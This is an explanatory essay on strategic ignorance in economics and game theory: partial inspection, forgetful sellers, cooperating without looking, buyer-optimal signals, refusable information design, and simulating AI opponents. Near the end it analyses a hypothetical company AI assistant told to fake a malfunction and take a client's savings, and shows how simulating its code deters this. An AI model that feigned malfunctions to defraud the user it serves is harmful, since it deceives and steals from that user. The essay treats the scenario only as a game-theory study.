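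Suppose an inspection discovers half of all investments and never reports one that isn't there. The supplier asks for 10 if the inspector finds adapted machines and 4 otherwise. Investing still costs the factory 3 and gives it an even chance of gaining 6, so it is willing to invest at random, and it can now do so 57% of the time. If it invested more often, a supplier whose inspector had found nothing would do better to ask for 10 anyway. Every sale goes through, and the total gain rises from 4 to about 5.7. It can't reach 7, because a supplier who was sure of the investment would always ask for 10. Nguyen and Tan note that companies that can't write a contract about the investment itself can often agree on how frequently one may inspect the other's facilities and which parts it may see.

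Some people are less grasping than this supplier and will leave a partner a fair share if they see that it has invested, but they can't do that if they don't know about the investment. *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?* (2007) reports an experiment that tested this. The results matched the standard theory when the situation left little room for fairness and reciprocity, but when there was enough room for them, hiding the investment did not increase it. Ignorance therefore seems to help when the parties don't expect kindness from each other.

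*Investing in a Relationship* identifies a different drawback, in a model where a principal invests before a long relationship with an agent. If the agent can't observe the returns, the principal keeps more of them. But visible returns would help the principal strengthen the agent's incentives, and hiding them loses part of that benefit. Which arrangement is better depends on the two sides' bargaining power.

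### When a contract removes the need for ignorance

The factory and the supplier could avoid all of this by fixing a price of 5 before the factory invests. The factory would gain 2, the supplier would gain 5, and what the supplier saw afterwards would not matter.

A fixed price works less well if each side will later learn something the other can't check. For example, the supplier's costs might turn out to be 12, in which case the two should not trade. Rogerson (1992), in *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, studies a general version in which any number of parties first invest and then must agree on a joint action. He proves that contracts leading to the best possible outcome exist under various assumptions about who knows what.

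*The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) explains why this works even when each side's value or cost is private. Under the contract, the parties report what they have learned, and payments are set so that each party can expect to receive all of any extra surplus it creates. Neither has a reason to misreport, since a false report could only reduce the total surplus, or to underinvest, since nobody else takes a share of what its investment adds.

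According to Schmitz, the parties must be able to commit to carrying out the contract even when both would prefer to change it. Each investment must also improve the investor's own position, as when a supplier lowers its own costs. If a supplier's investment instead raises the product's value to a buyer with private information, the best outcome may be unattainable even with a sophisticated contract. Ignorance is more useful where contracts can't achieve the best outcome, or where there is no court to enforce them.

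### Not knowing why someone failed

An ignorant party can also be easier to predict. A company that threatens to replace a contractor who fails has to be willing to follow through. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) argues that easier access to information about an agent's performance can make such threats harder to commit to, and so weaken the agent's incentives.

In an invented example of how this could happen, a company has two jobs to fill, one after the other. Half of all contractors are able. An able contractor succeeds 80% of the time with hard work and 40% of the time without it. The other contractors always fail. After the first job, the company can keep its contractor or hire a new one at random. Nobody works hard on the second job, because no job follows it.

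Suppose the company can easily find out why the first job went wrong. If the contractor is able, the company will keep them, since a new one would be able only half the time. Able contractors know they will stay on even if the first job fails, so they don't work hard. The company can expect 0.2 successes on the first job and 0.3 on the second, or 0.5 in all.

Now suppose the company can see only that the job failed. Even if able contractors work hard, only one in six of those who fail is able, so the company does best to replace anyone who fails. This makes the threat of replacement credible. An able contractor who values the second job enough will now work hard on the first. The company can expect 0.4 successes on the first job and 0.28 on the second, or 0.68 in all. That total already includes a loss of only 0.02 successes from replacing able contractors who had bad luck.

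A contractor who was unlucky would like to explain, so the company must be unable to check the explanation. The company benefits from being hard to reach, like the targets of threats in Schelling's essay. This may be one reason to buy from an independent firm instead of an in-house department, whose excuses are easier to verify. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information can strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

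### The forgetful monopolist

Sellers face a related problem with returning customers. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) retells an example by the computer engineer Wei Dai. A shop sells something to the same customer on two successive days. The customer wants at most one unit a day and can't store it. Each unit is worth the same amount, *v*, to the customer on both days, and the shop knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shop has plenty of stock, so all its revenue is profit.

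Suppose first that the shop remembers. A purchase on the first day reveals that the customer values the product highly, and the shop will charge more on the second. A customer who looks ahead may therefore refuse a price they would otherwise accept. Let *c* be the lowest value at which the customer buys on the first day, and work backwards:

- After a sale, the shop knows that *v* is between *c* and 1. If *c* is at least 0.5, its best price is *c*.
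- After a refusal, the shop knows that *v* is below *c*, and its best price is *c*/2.
- A customer with a value of exactly *c* gains *c* − *p* by buying at the first day's price *p*, and nothing on the second day. Waiting brings *c* − *c*/2. The two are equal when *c* = 2*p*.

A customer therefore buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least twice its price. Customers with values above *c* pay *c*/2 and then *c*, and those with values between *c*/2 and *c* pay *c*/2 on the second day only. The shop's average revenue is

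(1 − *c*)(3*c*/2) + (*c*/2)(*c*/2) = 1.5*c* − 1.25*c*².

The shop's average revenue is largest when *c* = 0.6. The shop then charges 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day it charges 0.6 after a sale or 0.3 after a refusal. It earns 0.9 from each customer with a value above 0.6 (40% of customers) and 0.3 from each customer with a value between 0.3 and 0.6 (30%), so its average revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

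Now suppose the shop forgets the customer overnight, and the customer knows it. Buying today can't affect tomorrow's price, so the customer buys whenever the price is below *v*. The shop charges 0.5 on both days, sells half the time, and earns an average of 0.50 over the two days.

Memory would still be an advantage against a customer who didn't look ahead. The table also shows this case for comparison, along with what customers gain on average.

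| Shop and customer | First-day price | Second-day price | Shop's revenue | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop remembers, customer looks ahead | 0.30 | 0.60 after a sale, 0.30 after a refusal | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Shop forgets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shop remembers, customer does not look ahead | 0.57 | 0.57 after a sale, 0.29 after a refusal | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Remembering earns the shop 0.07 more if the customer is naive and 0.05 less if the customer is not. Schlegel and Sun describe forgetting as a substitute for committing to a price. A shop that could commit to charging 0.5 on both days would do as well with a perfect memory as a shop that forgets.

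Customers are willing to buy without holding back from a shop that forgets their purchases, but none of them is better off for it. A shop that remembers has to offer a low price on the first day to overcome its customers' caution. As a result, a customer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.7 from the shop that remembers and only 0.6 from the one that forgets. A customer with a value of 0.4 gains 0.1 from the first and nothing from the second. In this model, a privacy rule that forced shops to delete their purchase records would help the shops at their customers' expense.

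The shop would also be tempted to promise to forget but secretly keep a record. It would then know on the second day who had refused to pay 0.5, and could offer those customers a price of 0.25, which would bring in another 0.0625 on average. But a customer with a value of 0.6 who suspected this would not buy on the first day, since waiting for the lower price would bring 0.35 instead of 0.2. The customer therefore needs some assurance that the record is gone. A shopkeeper can hardly provide it, though an AI agent running on suitable hardware might.

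Whether real sellers should want to forget depends on how much they can learn from their records. Laussel, Long and Resende (2020), in *The curse of knowledge*, extend the idea to a monopolist who sells over a long period and can sort customers by their purchase history. The firm makes more profit by charging everyone the same constant price than by collecting this coarse information. The results are very different if the firm can learn exactly what each past customer would have paid. The case for forgetting may therefore weaken as sellers get better at working out what their customers would pay.

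### Cooperating without looking

The shop gains by forgetting what its customer did, and people may also benefit from not finding out what they could gain by letting someone down. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use this example in *Cooperate without looking* to introduce what they call the envelope game.

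The game has two players, here called the helper and the partner. Each round goes as follows:

1. The helper receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by defecting, which means letting the partner down. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and otherwise high.
2. She decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

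When the helper cooperates, she gets *a* and the partner gets *b*, both positive. When she defects, the partner gets *d*, which is negative, and she gets *c*ₗ if the temptation is low or *c*ₕ if it is high, both more than *a*. The temptation is low with probability *p*. Hoffman and colleagues assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is negative, so the partner would rather have no relationship than one with a helper who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

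A helper who always cooperates can expect a total of *a*/(1 − *w*) from the relationship. Suppose the partner leaves if she ever looks or defects. Opening the envelope would end the relationship anyway, so she might as well defect whatever it contains. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

Suppose instead that the partner doesn't mind her looking and leaves only if she defects. She can now wait for a high temptation and take it. She will cooperate every time only if

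*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.

For the other side to trust her, the relationship has to be worth more to her than the average temptation if she doesn't look in the envelope, and more than the largest temptation if she does. When its value is between the two, she can be trusted only if she keeps the envelope closed.

For example, let *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *d* = −3, *c*ₗ = 2, *c*ₕ = 10, *p* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.8. The relationship is worth 5 to the helper, which is more than the average temptation of 4.4, so she will cooperate without looking. But the largest temptation is 10, so she can't be trusted if she looks. The table gives total expected payoffs, with the helper's first.

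| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves if she defects | Partner always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Looks and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 3.7, −0.2 | 8.4, −0.5 | 3.7, −0.2 |
| Always defects | 4.4, −3 | 4.4, −3 | 4.4, −3 |

If the partner tolerates looking, the helper does best to look and cooperate selectively. She gets 8.4, and he ends up worse off than if they had never interacted. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she does best to cooperate without looking, and each gets 5. There is always a bad equilibrium as well, in which she always defects and he always leaves.

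With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation depends on her not looking when the chance of another round is between about 77% and 90%. If the chance is lower, the relationship is too short to sustain any cooperation. If it is higher, future rounds are worth more to her than even the largest temptation, so her partner has no reason to care whether she looks.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that a partner benefits from watching whether the helper looks if there is even a small chance that she does. Otherwise he might not bother, since he gets 5 from a reliable helper whether he watches or not. They also simulated large populations in which successful strategies spread through learning or evolution. Cooperation without looking emerged as one of the stable outcomes, provided that enough partners walked away from helpers who looked. With the numbers above, about 72% of partners would have to do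 so.

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a four-stage game that the players go through only once. People who don't look show that a high temptation will not sway them, which makes them more attractive partners. But because the players have no future relationship to protect, this can work only if cooperating is better for the helper on average.

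### Do people trust those who don't check?

Hoffman and colleagues cite several findings that fit their model. In one experiment, participants who read about people returning a lost wallet judged those who returned it without hesitating more favorably than those who hesitated. In another, participants cooperated more with someone who had helped a third person if, at the time, it seemed that nobody could ever return the favor. People also consider a friendship less close when the friends repay favors immediately.

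This evidence is suggestive at best. The wallet study measured moral approval, not willingness to risk money on someone. Acting without hesitation may also be a sign of generosity in someone who would have done the same after careful thought. Another theory is that people cooperate quickly because cooperation usually benefits them and a rule of thumb saves effort. Hoffman and colleagues point out that this theory alone wouldn't predict greater trust in people who cooperate without thinking, which the wallet study seems to show.

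The model also requires partners to notice whether someone has looked. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people reveal deliberation through slower reactions, wider pupils and sometimes blushing or stammering. A program gives none of these signs, though a partner might be able to inspect its code instead.

The proposers whom responders distrusted in Cologne avoided learning about someone else's payoff, while the helper in the envelope game avoids learning what she herself could gain. Her ignorance makes it harder for her to act selfishly, so her partner has reason to welcome it.

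### When checking would serve both better

If an occasional defection does little harm, the partner can't credibly threaten to leave a helper who looks. Suppose that *d* is −1 instead of −3. A helper who looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low now brings the partner about 0.9 over the whole relationship. He would prefer the 5 he gets from one who never looks, but he would get nothing by leaving. The helper therefore looks, because she knows he won't leave just because she has looked.

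Refusing to look can be wasteful even when defection is harmful. In the main example, when the temptation is high, the helper gains 9 more by defecting than by cooperating, while the partner loses 4. They could share the net gain of 5, but a helper who never looks doesn't know when the temptation is high.

The envelope game has no way to compensate the partner. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and the two agree that the helper may look and defect, as long as she pays him 5 each time she defects. When the temptation is low, defecting would leave her with 2 − 5 = −3, so she cooperates. When it is high, she defects and has 5 left after paying him, and he ends up with 2 instead of 1. On average, she gets 2.2 a round and he gets 1.3, compared with 1 each if she never looked. He doesn't need to know what was in the envelope, because the payment keeps her from defecting when the temptation is low.

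The agreement doesn't need a court to enforce it. If the partner would leave over an unpaid debt, the helper pays, because keeping the 5 she owes would lose her future rounds worth 8.8. Commercial contracts that let either side cancel for a fixed fee work in much the same way. If no payment could make up for the harm, or if a helper who defects could disappear without paying, a partner has more reason to want someone who never checks.

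## What if information can be tailored instead of refused outright?

In the hold-up example, an inspection that found only half of a factory's investments produced a larger total gain than full or no visibility. A buyer can also do best with partial information, even when the information is about her own tastes and she could have all of it for free.

Suppose a seller has one item, which costs him nothing to supply, and names a take-it-or-leave-it price. The item's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she knows her value exactly, the seller charges 0.5, for the same reason as the forgetful shop on a single day. She buys half the time, and her average surplus is 0.125. If she knows nothing about her value, she will pay up to its average, which is also 0.5. The seller charges that, and her average surplus is 0.

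### Learning just enough to lower the price

Now suppose the buyer takes a test that shows only whether her value is above or below 0.618. After a low result, her best estimate of her value is 0.309, and after a high result it is 0.809. The seller knows about the test but not the result. If he charges 0.309, she always buys. If he charges 0.809, she buys 38% of the time, which also brings him an average of 0.309, so he gains nothing by charging more. At the lower price, her average surplus is 0.5 − 0.309 = 0.191. If the cutoff were slightly above 0.618, he would strictly prefer the lower price.

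Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, find the best signal the buyer could have. In this example, the signal leads her to estimate the good's value at between about 0.204 and 0.87, and the chance that her estimate is at least *s* is 0.204/*s* for any *s* in that range. A seller who charges *s* therefore earns *s* × 0.204/*s* = 0.204 on average at any price in that range. Since he earns the same from each, he is willing to charge the lowest, at which the buyer always buys.

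| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Her exact value | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Whether her value is above 0.618 | 0.309 | 100% | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| The best signal for her | 0.204 | 100% | 0.296 | 0.204 |

The buyer always buys, regardless of what the best signal shows, even though one time in five the item is worth less to her than the price. All of her gain comes from the signal's effect on the seller. He could charge her the average value without losing the sale if she knew nothing, and if she knew everything, enough buyers like her would have high values to make a price of 0.5 worthwhile. The best signal makes high estimates just rare enough that raising the price never increases his profit.

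The price can't go any lower because her estimates have to be accurate on average. If the lowest estimate is *q* and the highest is *B*, the condition that they average 0.5 is

*q*(1 + ln(*B*/*q*)) = 0.5.

A lower *q* therefore requires a higher *B*. But an estimate can be near 1 only if nearly all the values it is based on are near 1, and there are too few such values. The limit occurs at a price of 0.204.

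Roesler and Szentes prove that any signal that is best for the buyer leads to this same price and guarantees a sale. No signal can push the seller's revenue below 0.204. They suggest that an app that collects customer reviews helps a single customer choose, but could leave some customers worse off if stores respond to better-informed customers by raising prices.

### When the seller cannot see what the buyer learned

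The low price depends on the seller knowing which signal the buyer has used. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, study a buyer who chooses her signal in private. If the price were 0.204, she would gain by finding out whether her value was below it and, if so, not buying. This would raise her surplus from 0.296 to 0.317. The seller would expect her to do this, so he would no longer charge 0.204.

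When learning is free, this game has several equilibria. In the best one for both sides, the buyer learns her exact value and the price is 0.5, as before. In the worst, she uses the signal that Roesler and Szentes recommend, but the seller charges 0.715 and her surplus is only about 0.04. He is willing to charge this much because he earns the same 0.204 at any price in the range. She has no reason to learn more because she already knows from the signal whether her value is above 0.715, which is all she needs to know at that price.

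The worst equilibrium may be hard to avoid, even though a buyer can always learn everything for free. Ravid and colleagues find that as a small cost of information shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium rather than the best.

To see why, suppose the seller always charged the same price. The buyer would then pay only for a yes-or-no answer about whether to buy, since anything more detailed would cost extra without changing her decision. Each answer would give her a different estimate of the good's value, and the seller would set his price equal to one of the two estimates. She would buy after either answer if he chose the lower estimate, and would gain nothing from buying if he chose the higher one. Since the answer wouldn't benefit her in either case, she wouldn't pay for it.

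The buyer will therefore learn something only if the seller's price is unpredictable. The seller will vary his price only if several prices earn him the same amount, which again leads to the pattern of estimates that Roesler and Szentes found. As the cost of learning disappears, the price settles at 0.715. Ravid and colleagues conclude that a trader who already has information may get much better terms than one who can only acquire it cheaply.

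The same signal is worth 0.296 or 0.04 to the buyer, depending on whether the seller can observe that she chose it. She has to convince him that she learned nothing beyond what the signal revealed, which is harder than showing him that she used it.

### Refusing to inspect when the price is too high

A buyer can do better still if her willingness to look depends on the price. *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information* (Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara, 2023) gives the example of a house buyer. She will waive the inspection if the price is low enough, inspect if it is intermediate, and not bother to see the house if it is high.

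In the basic model, inspection is free, and the buyer commits to staying uninformed if the price is above her average value. An uninformed buyer would reject such a price, so the seller has no reason to ask for it. The buyer then has more freedom in choosing a signal, because she no longer has to make high estimates rare enough to discourage very high prices. She can bunch all her above-average estimates at a single high value. That raises their average, which allows the low estimates to be lower, and this lowers the price.

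If the item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to the buyer, the price falls from 0.187 under the Roesler and Szentes signal to 0.159, and her surplus rises from 0.313 to 0.341. The gain is smaller when her value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In that case, the price falls from 0.204 to about 0.197, according to the formulas of Liu and colleagues.

If inspection is expensive, a buyer may not need to commit formally to skipping it at very high prices, since everyone can see that it wouldn't be worth paying for. In one version of the model, the buyer can promise to inspect at intermediate prices but can't promise not to inspect at high ones. She then does better when inspection costs more, up to a point, because her refusal to inspect is credible over a wider range of prices. She never pays for an inspection, since the seller offers a price low enough for her to buy without one.

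If the buyer can't promise to inspect either, the result depends on whether she needs the inspection. When the item is always worth more to her than to the seller, she will usually do worse than with the Roesler and Szentes signal. The seller can safely ask for slightly more than the lowest price, because she wouldn't bother to inspect at that price.

But suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 0.5 more or 0.5 less to the buyer than to the seller. Without an inspection, trade produces no gain on average. If inspecting costs 0.1, a buyer who commits to it in advance can expect a surplus of only 0.009 after paying, while one who waits to see the price can expect 0.038. The seller keeps the price lower for the buyer who waits because she might otherwise walk away without inspecting.

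### Hearing only part of a message

In these examples, the buyer uses a test or an inspection to learn what the good is worth to her. Someone who must learn from another person's actions has a further reason to limit what she sees, because that person may act differently if he knows she is watching.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch of her company. The branch is viable with probability 2/3. She gets 1 if she makes the right decision and 0 otherwise. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and chooses whether to invest in new equipment. He gets 2 if the branch stays open, plus 1 if his investment decision suits the branch, which means investing only if it is viable.

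If the executive sees the manager's decision, she learns nothing from it. She would close any branch whose manager's choice suggested it was failing, so managers of failing branches make the same choice as managers of viable ones. She therefore keeps the branch open and is right two-thirds of the time. If she sees nothing, the manager has no reason to pretend, but she is still right only two-thirds of the time.

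Suppose an intermediary watches the manager. The intermediary reports "fine" whenever the manager invests. When the manager doesn't invest, the intermediary reports "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The manager of a failing branch can invest and get 2 for certain, or not invest and get 1 plus an even chance of another 2. Both options average 2, so he is willing to make the honest choice. The executive closes the branch after "bad" and keeps it open after "fine", and she is right five-sixths of the time.

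She could get the same result by promising to close only half of the branches that don't invest, but managers would know that she would want to close them all if she could see which ones they were. A branch reported as "fine" is viable with probability 4/5, so she wants to keep it open even without a promise.

Whitmeyer proves that limiting what the receiver sees is always as good as a binding promise if she has only two possible actions and cares about the sender's behavior only for what it reveals. For example, she may be deciding whether to close a branch or keep it open. A promise that sometimes requires her to close a branch when, given the intermediary's report, she would rather keep it open cannot be the best promise, because she could do better by keeping every branch open. This argument fails with three or more actions, because replacing one action with another may change how the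 sender behaves.

In the two-action case, a receiver who can choose how much she sees also never loses by getting extra information before the sender acts, while a receiver who sees everything sometimes loses by getting it.

Whitmeyer cites two experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim that partially support this idea. In the first, adding noise to people's answers could make people much more truthful, but the noise sometimes destroyed more information than the extra honesty added. In the second, an intermediary encouraged senders to reveal more, and receivers earned more as a result.

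### Designing a report that people can refuse

Information design is the study of which signals to give players so that their own choices lead to a chosen outcome. The standard theory assumes that players read whatever the designer sends them. The procurement agency's report failed because the small company could refuse it, and Taneva and Wiseman build a general model of this problem. It works as follows:

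1. The designer announces how each player's private message will depend on the facts. She can't change this rule later.
2. Chance determines the facts, and the designer sends the messages.
3. All the players decide at the same time whether to look at their own message or ignore it. Everyone sees these decisions, and nobody can reverse them.
4. Those who chose to look read their messages, and then all the players act at the same time.

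If the designer wants a player to look, the player must expect to do at least as well by looking as by openly refusing. The other players will adjust their behavior after a refusal, and the harshest outcome the designer can threaten is the resulting equilibrium that is worst for the refuser. The other players would not carry out a harsher threat.

The designer can raise a player's payoff from looking at information or lower the payoff from refusing it, but these two aims can conflict. For example, one player may need certain information to punish another for refusing. The punishing player will also have that information when nobody refuses, and may use it in a way the designer doesn't want.

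Theorem 1 in the paper identifies every outcome that a designer can achieve. In the standard theory, each message can be a single recommended action, and the achievable outcomes are those in which all the players want to follow their recommendations. When players can refuse information, a message may have to list several actions, one for each possible set of players who look at their messages. Players must want to follow these recommendations and to look or ignore as planned. A player who ignores a message must act without its guidance. Taneva and Wiseman call a plan that meets these conditions an ignorance-permissive Bayes correlated equilibrium.

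Theorem 2 shows that the best plan may require a player to ignore a message some of the time. In the example, Player 1 gets 1 if he looks at his message. If he refuses to look, he gets 2 when Player 2 has looked, but when both have refused, there is an equilibrium in which he gets 0. The designer wants Player 2 to be informed, but Player 1 will look only if there is a risk that Player 2 won't. If Player 2 looks half the time, Player 1 gets an average of 1 by refusing, which is no better than looking. The designer then gets 0.75, while a plan in which both players always look would give her at most 0.5.

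Sending Player 2 a blank message half the time would not have the same effect, because Player 1 couldn't tell whether the message was blank. His payoff can be held to 0 only if both players know that Player 2 is uninformed.

### Does the option to refuse help the players?

The right to refuse information can leave every player worse off, even if the designer only wants to help them. Taneva and Wiseman prove this in Theorem 3 with a game in which a full report would maximize the players' total payoff if they had to read it. The table shows what happens when they can refuse, with Player 1's payoff first.

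| | Player 2 looks | Player 2 ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 looks | 1.11, 1.11 | 0.14, 1.12 |
| Player 1 ignores | 1.12, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Each player does slightly better by ignoring the report, whatever the other does. Both therefore ignore it and get 0.15 instead of 1.11. A different report might give them more than 0.15, but none can give both players 1.11, because that requires both to know all the facts.

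The right to refuse is more useful against a designer who wants to mislead. Suppose two firms each choose between projects E and F, and only one project can succeed. A firm earns nothing if it picks the wrong project, 1 if it alone picks the right one, and 2 if both firms pick the right one. The designer wants both firms to pick the wrong one.

If the firms had to read her messages, she would recommend the same project to both and make it the right one only a third of the time. A firm that follows the recommendation has a one-third chance of earning 2, and a firm that does the opposite has a two-thirds chance of earning 1. Both choices average 0.67, so the firms are willing to follow the recommendation.

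But if one firm openly refuses to look at the recommendation, the other has no reason to follow it. The other firm does the opposite and picks the right project two-thirds of the time. The firm that refused can pick a project at random and average 0.83. To keep both firms looking, the designer has to recommend the right project about 39% of the time, which raises each firm's average to 0.79.

The firms would gladly have read a truthful report. They have a reason to refuse the designer's report only because she made it misleading.

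### Telling speculators more than they need to know

The possibility of refusal can also force a designer to disclose information that works against her. Taneva and Wiseman show this with a model of currency attacks, which is simplest with two speculators. The currency is equally likely to be weak or strong. One speculator can bring down a weak currency, but a strong one falls only if both attack. A speculator who stays out gets 0, and one who attacks gets the following payoff.

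| Currency | Other speculator attacks | Other speculator stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 2 |
| Strong | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the designer is a central bank that wants to prevent a successful attack on its currency. If it discloses nothing, both speculators attack. If they have to read its messages, its best plan is to advise them to stay out whenever the currency is strong, and also half the time when it is weak. After this advice, the currency is strong with probability 2/3. A speculator who attacks alone then has an expected payoff of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0, which is no better than staying out. The bank avoids a successful attack 75% of the time, and each speculator's average payoff is 0.25.

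This plan fails if a speculator can openly refuse to read the bank's advice. An uninformed speculator will want to attack unless the other speculator will attack exactly when the currency is weak. The other can't do that, because the advice doesn't always reveal when the currency is weak. So the uninformed speculator attacks, the other does best by attacking too, and each gets a payoff of 1, which is more than the 0.25 they would get by reading the advice.

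The bank's only remedy is to reveal everything. A speculator who looks can then attack exactly when the currency is weak, which brings him 0.5. One who has refused to look can expect 0 whether he attacks or stays out, and there is an equilibrium in which he stays out. The speculator therefore chooses to look.

| What the bank discloses | Chance of avoiding a successful attack if speculators must look | Chance if they can refuse |
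|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Partial advice | 75% | 0% |
| Whether the currency is weak | 50% | 50% |

Full disclosure is the only policy that works here. In standard information design it would be a mistake, because it lowers the bank's chance of success from 75% to 50%.

However, the example no longer works if two speculators who attack a weak currency each get even slightly more than 1. An uninformed speculator will then always attack, so both speculators can secure their best outcome by refusing to look, and no disclosure policy can help the bank.

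The 50% also depends on players settling on the equilibrium the designer prefers. Taneva and Wiseman assume this throughout, so their theorems describe the best outcome a designer could hope for. When both speculators know that the currency is strong, staying out is an equilibrium, but so is attacking together, which would give each a payoff of 1. If they expected each other to attack, full disclosure would fail too.

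The model also requires refusals to be public and irrevocable. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that an online meeting comes close to this if everyone invited can see who has joined. Even then, someone who stayed away might learn from a colleague afterwards what was said.

Finally, players in the model must read the whole message or none of it. A player who could publicly choose to read only part might do better, as the buyer did with her partial signal. Taneva and Wiseman leave that possibility to future work.

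## When is an agent worse off for being able to predict its opponent?

A player can also decline to learn what its opponent is about to do. AI agents are programs, so one agent may be able to simulate another by running a copy of it, and see its move before choosing its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses simulation as one way dealings between AI agents could come to differ from dealings between people. A rough version already exists in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), where a language model that negotiates for one side gets help from a model that reads the negotiation so far and answers as the opponent would.

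### Paying to see the other player's move

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds an option to an ordinary game. One player, the simulator, can pay a cost *c* to learn exactly which move the other player, the target, will make, and then make its best reply. The target knows about this option but can't tell whether the simulator is using it.

If the target behaves the same whether or not it is simulated, Good's theorem applies to its moves just as it does to the weather, and free simulation can't hurt the simulator.

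The target may change its behavior when it is being simulated. If the simulator always simulates, it makes its best reply to whatever the target does. The target can therefore pick the move that will give it the best outcome once the simulator replies, just as if the target were the leader, moving first in full view, and the simulator were the follower.

### A game in which the simulator loses

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small game. The simulator's payoff comes first.

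| | Target plays L | Target plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the target does better with L whatever the simulator plays. The simulator expects L and plays D, so the simulator gets 2 and the target gets 1. A target that expects the simulator to predict its move also expects it to answer L with D, which gives the target 1, and R with U, which gives the target 2. The target therefore plays R, and the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

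The simulator predicts the target's move correctly with or without simulation. Without simulation, it can work out from the payoffs that the target will play L, but it can't tell if the target plays R instead, so the target gains nothing by playing R. Simulation hurts the simulator because it lets the simulator react to R, which gives the target a reason to play R.

One might expect a simulator to avoid this by leaving a free option unused. But suppose the target is already playing R. Simulating then costs nothing and does no harm, so the simulator has no reason to stop. If it simulates with probability *s* and otherwise plays U, the target gets 2 from R in either case, while L would bring it

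*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 3 = 3 − 2*s*.

R is the target's best choice if *s* is at least one half. This leads to an equilibrium in which the simulator gets only 1. Giving up simulation would help only if the target found out, as with the small company's refusal to read the agency's report.

The old equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 and 1, still exists when simulating doesn't reduce the simulator's payoff, but even a tiny chance that the target will play R by mistake makes simulating better than playing D blindly. The simulator will then always simulate, and the target will play R on purpose. A small reduction in payoff for simulating makes the old equilibrium more stable. If the reduction is 0.1, simulating a target that usually plays L is worthwhile only if the chance of R is above 10%.

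The bad equilibrium can also survive if simulating slightly reduces the simulator's payoff, although both players must then randomize. If the reduction is 0.1, the target plays L 5% of the time, and the simulator simulates half the time and plays U the other half. The payoffs are 0.95 for the simulator and 2 for the target.

Economists had already found that small obstacles to observation can remove a leader's advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, both players get the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), slight noise in the observation also eliminates the first mover's advantage. This happens in the game above because a simulator that is certain the target will play R won't accept a lower payoff to check, and it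 will dismiss a noisy reading of L as an error. The target can then safely play L. However, this protection is unreliable. It fails in the equilibrium with randomizing, and Morgan and Vardy find that the leader's advantage returns when players are less than fully rational.

### When prediction makes trust possible

In other games, the target's lead benefits both players. Kovařík and colleagues describe a client deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. An honest assistant would earn a $50,000 profit, which the client and the company would split equally. But the company may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. The client expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither side gains anything.

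Now the company shares some of the assistant's code, and for $7,000 the client can hire a programmer to run it and see what it will do. She can't simply trust the company every time, because it would then cheat. If she always simulated, the company would always be honest, and she would be wasting $7,000. The equilibrium therefore lies in between:

- Trusting blindly costs the client $100,000 whenever the company cheats, while simulating costs $7,000 every time. The two are equally good if the company cheats 7% of the time.
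- Honesty brings the company $25,000. Cheating brings it $150,000 if the client trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equally good if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

On average, the client gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. A lower simulation cost would not make the client simulate more often, because the frequency that keeps the company in check doesn't depend on the cost. At $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time, and her gain would rise to $23,750. Any positive cost also allows a bad equilibrium. At $7,000, a client who expects the company to cheat at least 72% of the time won't simulate and will keep her money in the bank.

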